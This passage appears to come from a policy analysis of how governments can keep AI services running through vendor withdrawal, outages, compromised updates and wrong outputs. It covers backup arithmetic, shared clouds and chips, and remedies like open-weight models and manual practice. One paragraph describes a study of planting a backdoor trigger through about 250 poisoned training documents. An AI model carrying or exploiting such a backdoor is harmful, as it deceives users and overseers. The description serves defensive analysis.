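| Withdrawn | At once, sometimes with notice | A copy the government runs itself, or a vendor elsewhere | A second vendor that must obey the same order |
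| Compromised | After months, or never | Testing updates, and limiting what the system can reach | A backup that installs the same update |
| Wrong | After years, or never | Independent records, and people free to challenge the output | Keeping the system running |

### A failure of each kind

Microsoft's email service, Teams chat and AI assistant, Copilot, stopped working around midday, US time, on Thursday 12 November 2026. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour, and Microsoft didn't announce a full recovery until Saturday, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). The governments of Japan, Singapore and Australia said the outage had affected some of their operations. A judge in Manchester halted a trial and sent the jurors home. British police couldn't receive crime reports online but could still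 ask people to phone in urgent ones.

The outage also affected AI tools made by other companies. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, described a narrower problem with the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude read a customer's Microsoft files. The models themselves apparently kept running, but for an official who needed one to search the ministry's email, the effect would have been much the same as if the model had failed.

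The best-known reported withdrawal of service involves the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports the company as saying it stayed in contact with the court during the "disconnecting" of Khan's account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives another version of Microsoft's account, in which the court itself moved Khan's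 email to Proton.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, which could be true even if one prosecutor lost his email while all his colleagues kept theirs. It remains unclear who disconnected Khan, but the court's prosecutor lost his usual email because of sanctions by a state that doesn't belong to the court. Microsoft later changed its policies, and The Forward, an American news outlet, reported that the company did not cut off four more court officials when Trump sanctioned them. That is reassuring, although Microsoft could easily reverse those policies.

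A compromised system looks normal to its users while an intruder controls part of it. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to break into at least nine US federal agencies. Those agencies had followed the usual security advice to install updates promptly. The hackers had months of access before FireEye, a security company they had also hacked, discovered them in December.

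From 1999, British Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, software from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Bugs in the software made money appear to be missing, and for years the Post Office believed Horizon over the people who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019, a High Court judge found that the bugs could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

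A second copy of Horizon would have reported the same missing money. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the accused couldn't see most of the records that might have contained it. A benefits office that treats a language model's findings as correct until the claimant disproves them would put claimants in the same position.

### The arithmetic of backup

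A system that is down 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If a ministry has two such systems and they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several systems meant to back each other up. Suppose a tenth of each system's downtime comes from such events. Both systems are then down together 0.1% of the time for shared reasons. Each is also down 0.9% of the time for its own reasons, and those separate failures sometimes coincide:

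0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%

The ministry now has no working system for about nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as it would if the failures were independent.

| Number of systems | All down, if failures are independent | All down, if a tenth of downtime is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
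| 8 | Practically never | 8.8 hours |

A ministry with two systems would avoid only about 43 minutes of downtime a year by adding six more. It would avoid more than four hours by cutting the share of downtime that affects all its systems at once from a tenth to a twentieth. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, and a ministry can only reduce it by finding out what its suppliers have in common.

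Hidden faults make the real figures worse. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported that Microsoft traced its November failure to two bugs, one that had gone undetected for three months and one that appeared a day before the outage. A backup can also be broken for months without anyone noticing, because nobody is using it. If a ministry tests its backup once a year, a hidden fault will go undetected for six months on average, compared with about two weeks if it tests monthly.

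### What AI vendors share

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages at any one of them are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down together. OpenAI's first fault lasted from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time, and Anthropic's ended at 9:16, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude and Grok began having trouble more than an hour before OpenAI, according to the timeline in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. All three therefore had problems at once for at least 34 minutes.

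If each service were down 1% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be down together for a total of about 34 minutes every 65 years. But the assumption of independence is too simple, so the overlap is less suspicious than this calculation makes it look. Outages probably cluster in American working hours, when most people use the services and engineers make changes to them. These outages were also partial, and partial outages are more common than complete ones.

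Two of the three failures may plausibly be linked. Grok's owner said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to rent more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). The deal covers all of Colossus 1, according to the research group Epoch AI, which assumes that Anthropic was using it by June. But Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue" and didn't name a provider, and OpenAI blamed a routing error of its own. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. As CircleID points out, a customer whose main system and backup fail in the same hour has much the same problem whether or not the failures are connected.

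AI companies also share clouds in a less visible way, by selling access to their models through them. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). An agency that reaches Claude through Google's cloud and keeps Gemini as a backup could lose both in one Google outage. In October a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres and disrupted services for about six hours, affecting courts, hospitals and banks. Google also blamed a misconfigured power controller, so equipment that manages a backup can itself cause several services to fail at once.

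An enemy can also attack cloud data centres. Drones hit several of Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, at the start of the war with Iran, and Haranas reports that further drone activity disrupted them weeks later. Customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. The arithmetic above assumes outages come at random times, but a defence ministry is most likely to lose its data centres during a war, when it needs them most.

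Chip supply is harder to diversify. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and the ones Google designs for itself. Existing data centres could keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, but every vendor would struggle at once to replace or add chips.

The vendors also train their models on much of the same public text, which may be one reason the models make correlated errors in judgement. An attacker could exploit this by planting web pages that end up in several vendors' training data at once. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of models of several sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make even the largest model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. However, the models were far smaller than today's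 best, and gibberish is easy to notice.

Integrators are the last shared part. Every language model in Maven reaches users through Palantir's software. If that software were down 0.5% of the time and each model 1%, a user with one model would lose access for about 131 hours a year. Adding three models that fail independently would reduce this to about 44 hours. Adding more would barely help, because almost all the remaining downtime would come from Palantir's software.

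### When everyone patches at once

Security updates may also be becoming a common cause of failure. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in the past few months, so companies have to install more fixes with less time to test them. In the week of Microsoft's outage, a router problem in Arkansas caused the Federal Aviation Administration to lose radar data and aircraft communications, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. The National Security Agency's classified network also went down. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before.

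Clayton's explanation only partly fits the known facts. Microsoft mentioned a recent update to its servers, but it also blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity. The FAA's contractor blamed two incompatible types of router, and officials haven't given a cause for the NSA's failure.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers at many hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres had already installed it automatically.

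Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of crashing every system that installs it. A ministry that patches its main system and its backup on the same night has a 2% chance of losing both. If it patches one a day before the other, a bad patch crashes only the first, but the second stays open to attackers for an extra day. That delay becomes more dangerous as AI makes it faster to find and exploit flaws.

### Several vendors

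In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to provide AI for its classified networks, the largest attempt so far to make a government's AI supply resilient. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet on Memorandum 11, promises new high-security computing centres, which would help with a shortage that extra vendors can't fix.

The eight companies provide fewer than eight independent backups because some rely on others for computing and chips. Google and SpaceX make models and run their own data centres. OpenAI makes models but rents much of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, all three also on the list. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them, and Reflection is a young company that develops open-weight models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are the four companies that won the Pentagon's main cloud contract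 in 2022, so several of the models may run in the same few secure clouds.

The agreements deal best with slow failures. If a vendor goes bankrupt, falls behind or rejects the government's terms, the Pentagon can replace it faster because it has already negotiated with competitors. The agreements don't help a targeting cell whose model stops in the middle of an operation unless another model is already connected and tested for the same work.

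Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the new models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". This is a good reason to buy several, but a command that uses ChatGPT for planning and Grok for quick answers has no backup for either task. A backup also needs spare capacity. If two models each serve 100,000 people and can each handle 130,000, the failure of one leaves 200,000 people trying to use the other. Either 70,000 of them get nothing or the service slows down for everyone, so the department needs to decide in advance who gets priority.

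### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, can't take back a copy that a government has already downloaded. The government can keep running the model on its own computers even if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to deal with the government.

A weaker model can still be a useful backup in an emergency. If a frontier model handles 95% of a ministry's urgent tasks well enough and an older open-weight model handles 80%, the older one preserves about five sixths of that ability during an outage. But the ministry's saved copy doesn't improve with time, and the ministry needs its own chips and engineers to run it. If somebody planted a fault in the training data, every copy of the model has it.

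Building a model from scratch gives a state more control over what goes into it. Toh and Mullins want the US government to start with the data that military models learn from and process, rather than try to do without commercial technology. They accept that the government would have to pay for some inefficiency while it rebuilt its expertise. They also link to a report that the US Navy couldn't move a custom cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it, so owning a system doesn't guarantee being able to move it.

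State-built models also have a political drawback. A vendor can refuse to let a government use its model for a particular purpose, but a ministry that builds its own model has no outside supplier to object, and the legislature may learn little about the model beyond its budget.

### Contracts that let a customer leave

A portability clause requires a vendor to hand over a customer's data, instructions and records in a form a rival can use. The European Union's Data Act has required something similar of cloud companies since September 2025. Providers can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027 they may not charge for switching. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told US civilian agencies to guard against becoming locked in to one vendor when they buy AI.

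When an agency switches AI models, the most useful thing to carry over may be a set of test cases. An agency that has kept 500 past questions with checked answers can test a new model on them in a day and see where it does worse than the old one. Without them, the agency has to discover the differences during live work.

No contract clause can make another vendor's model respond the same way, however, and nobody can enforce a contract against a vendor that is bankrupt or under a foreign government's orders. Even with a perfect portability clause in the International Criminal Court's contract, Khan would still have needed another email provider that morning.

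### People who can work without it

Staff who practise working by hand can keep essential tasks going whichever way the system fails, though more slowly. After a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper, and restoring the computers took about four months. In 2015, after a gap of years, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

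Regular practice at handling cases by hand can help an office keep up with urgent work when its AI system fails. Suppose an office of 50 people uses a model to handle 1,000 cases a day, of which 150 are urgent. By hand, a practised officer completes four cases a day and an unpractised one completes two. If the model fails, a practised staff can handle 200 cases a day, enough to cover all the urgent ones, while an unpractised staff can handle only 100, leaving 50 urgent cases waiting each day.

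If the whole office worked by hand for one day a month, it would lose 800 of its 20,000 monthly cases, or 4% of its output. A minister would see that loss every month but the benefit only in a crisis, so the practice would be easy to cut. If a different ten of the fifty officers did it each month, the loss would fall to 0.8%, and every officer would practise once every five months. The cases done by hand would also provide an independent check on the model's answers, making this one of the few remedies that could also reveal faults like those in Horizon.

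However much they practice, people can't review a day's worth of satellite video by hand or respond to a cyberattack that lasts seconds. For those tasks, a government office needs a simpler automated system as a fallback, or a rule for what to shut down until the AI system is working again.

### Logs that outsiders can read

Records of what the system did can help people discover that it is compromised or wrong. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and the Post Office resisted disclosing it when the branch managers sued. An inspector with a right to read that log could have raised doubts years earlier.

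The inspector also needs to be independent. American agencies rely on outside assessors to verify the security of cloud services, but Dudley found that the companies being assessed pay the assessors. The small federal office that is supposed to check the services' security was also an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

If one in every 1,000 of a model's findings contains a serious error, an inspector who checks 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and 3,000 checks raise the chance to 95%. This works only if the inspector has another way to tell whether a finding is correct. A log can show that Horizon reported £5,000 missing, but somebody still has to count the cash or trace the transactions to learn whether it really is. Logs from a surveillance system also contain the private information it has processed, so they need protection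 too.

### What countries have achieved so far

Khan's loss of his account alarmed European governments that rely on American software. Critics quoted in heise online's *Criminal Court* urgently demanded alternatives. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package developed for the German government.

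The clearest results come from ordinary office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs in October 2025, after about six months of work and some complaints from staff. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million. If those figures held, the savings would cover that cost in a little over seven months.

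Efforts to build national AI models have had more mixed results. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with its training data and code, so that anyone could inspect how they had made it. It performed about as well as good open models from the year before, well behind the leading models. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to run models from the French company Mistral on French infrastructure. This protects the ministry from foreign government orders but makes it more dependent on one domestic supplier.

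South Korea's programme shows how difficult independence is to define. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build a national model, and at the first review, in January 2026, it dropped two. One was the internet company Naver, which had used a component from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The component was openly available and Alibaba couldn't have withdrawn it. The rule against using it therefore protected the country's ability to build such parts more than its ability to keep a service running.

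None of these models seems to match the best American ones, so a state that insists on a domestic model may have to accept worse work every day to protect itself against a rare cut-off. That sacrifice is small for email and word processing. A cyber defence unit facing an attacker with a frontier model might find it unacceptable, and would do better to keep the domestic model as a backup.

### When resilience weakens restraint

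Any arrangement that protects a government against the loss of a vendor also makes it easier to replace a vendor that refuses to help. In 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands by then, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions.

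Unit 8200 was resilient in the engineering sense, because it lost a supplier and apparently kept its data. Microsoft's refusal may have changed little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded, except where the recordings were stored.

Sam Altman described the same pressure when he told OpenAI's staff, in remarks Tillipman quotes, that a rival would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." This was Altman's guess about xAI, and it also gave him an excuse for accepting the Pentagon's terms. But any one willing vendor would create the same pressure.

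Vendors can refuse in ways that do less damage to essential services. Microsoft said it had disabled "a set of services" for one unit and did not cut off the whole defence ministry. A contract could let a vendor refuse a new use at once but require it to keep existing essential services running for, say, 90 days. That would give the government time to find a replacement, and a dispute over surveillance wouldn't shut down a hospital system. The Pentagon would object that the disputed use might be the essential one, as in missile defence. That is a good reason to settle such limits before the system goes into service.

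If a ministry alone decides which tasks are essential, it can include a domestic surveillance programme, and the public will pay for backups that keep the programme running through every refusal. A legislature could instead approve the list of essential tasks and fund backups only for those. Any limits it wrote into law would apply to the backups too.

Trained staff can ease this conflict, because the people who keep a service going during an outage can also refuse an illegal order. The other remedies involve harder trade-offs.

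| Remedy | Resilience | Oversight | Civil liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Good against withdrawal, weaker against outages if they share a cloud | Weaker, since the government can replace a vendor that objects | Little protection unless the same limits bind them all |
| Open-weight models on government computers | Good against withdrawal, but the copy ages | No vendor can watch or block a use, though outsiders can test the same model | Depends on the law |
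| State-built models | Good against foreign cut-offs, but costly and often behind the frontier | The legislature controls the budget but may not see the uses | Depends on the law, with no supplier to refuse |
| Portability contracts | Shorten replacement, but don't help on the first day | Help if auditors can rerun old cases on a new model | Little direct effect |
| Staff who practise without AI | Keep urgent work going in all four kinds of failure, but slowly | Better, since more people understand the work and can report abuse | Better, since people can refuse |
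| Logs open to outside inspectors | Help to find errors and intrusions, but not to restore service | Much better, if the inspectors are independent | Better, if the logs themselves are secure |
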